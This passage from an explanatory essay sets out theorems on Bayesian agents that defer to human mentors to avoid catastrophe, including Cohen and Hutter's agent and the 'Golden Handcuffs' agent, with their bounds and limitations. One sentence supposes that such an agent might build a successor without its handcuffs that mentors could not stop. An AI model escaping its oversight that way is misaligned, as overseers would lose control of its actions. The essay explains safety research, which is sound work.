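The proof relies on the same trick as a dogmatic prior, but uses it to prevent catastrophes. Until E happens, evidence can't lower the altered environment's weight relative to the true environment's, and the true environment's weight is unlikely to fall far. As long as the altered environment stays among those the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers.

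If w_E is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β = 0.99999. The designer doesn't have to describe the catastrophe, but without a description they can't calculate w_E or know whether β is high enough. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which should raise both the weight of the true environment and w_E. The theorem also requires that the agent's lists include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive number. The computation is intractable except for very simple lists.

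A mentor can avoid a catastrophe without being able to recognise it. For example, a pilot may never attempt a fatal sequence of control movements simply because it is long and strange. If an agent proposed that sequence one movement at a time, the pilot might not see the danger.

The agent can also do better than the mentor. If a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, the agent takes the better action more than half the time.

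### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect from a single prior. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it could gain little and lose a lot by trying anything new.

A mentor takes over whenever the value of the agent's best plan is −1 or less, on a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. With L = 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger this even if the plan otherwise earns 1 forever, because 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1. To learn, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor at step t with probability t^(−1/3), for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.

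The first of two proven results is that the number of steps, out of the first T, on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). This result assumes that the true environment has positive weight and never gives negative rewards.

The second result assumes AIXI's kind of prior. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E, the agent never causes E before a mentor does, provided that

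L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant. The prior includes environments that behave normally until E happens and then give −L forever. They have enough weight to push the value of causing E below the threshold if L is this large.

Each additional bit in the description of the catastrophe doubles the L that the theorem requires. The mentors' share of steps also falls slowly. With γ = 0.99, the exploration schedule alone assigns them about 70 per cent of steps around step one million and 26 per cent around step one billion.

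Ebtekar and Cohen consider their agent simpler than the 2020 one, and their safety bound doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is. But the agent can't be computed, and it treats good novelties like bad ones, so it may never achieve anything its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might then be unable to stop that successor.

When it acts for itself, this agent maximises expected reward under one prior, as the strict axioms require. But it plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so the agent and mentors together do not follow the best policy under that prior.

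### Where the weights come from

A Bayesian can argue that a prior is the only guide when nobody can experiment. Opening the left door has the higher expected value exactly when heaven is more likely to be there, so anyone who opens it acts as if they believed that. The optimistic and worst-case rules, applied to the two environments without weights, give no reason to prefer either door. This is a good argument for having a prior, but not for any particular one.

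An agent with the weights reversed is just as consistent, and it opens the right-hand door. If heaven is on the left in nine cases out of ten, that agent ends up in hell nine times out of ten, and nothing it could have observed beforehand would have corrected it. AIXI's weights don't resolve this, because they depend on the choice of universal computer.

People rarely face irreversible choices without any relevant evidence. A chemist who wants to know whether a kilogram of a compound will explode can test a milligram. But the test helps only if her prior connects small quantities with large ones, which the axioms don't require.

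An adviser can make the weights on the doors matter less. Suppose one agent gives the left door a weight of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and both believe that an adviser points to the correct door 99 per cent of the time. If the adviser points to the right-hand door, the first agent lowers its weight on the left door from 0.9 to 0.009/0.108, or about 0.08. Both agents therefore follow the advice, as they would with any adviser they considered more than 90 per cent reliable.

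Their agreement now depends on a shared belief about the adviser. They can check the adviser's record on decisions that people survived, but applying that record to this door requires a further assumption that the axioms don't supply.
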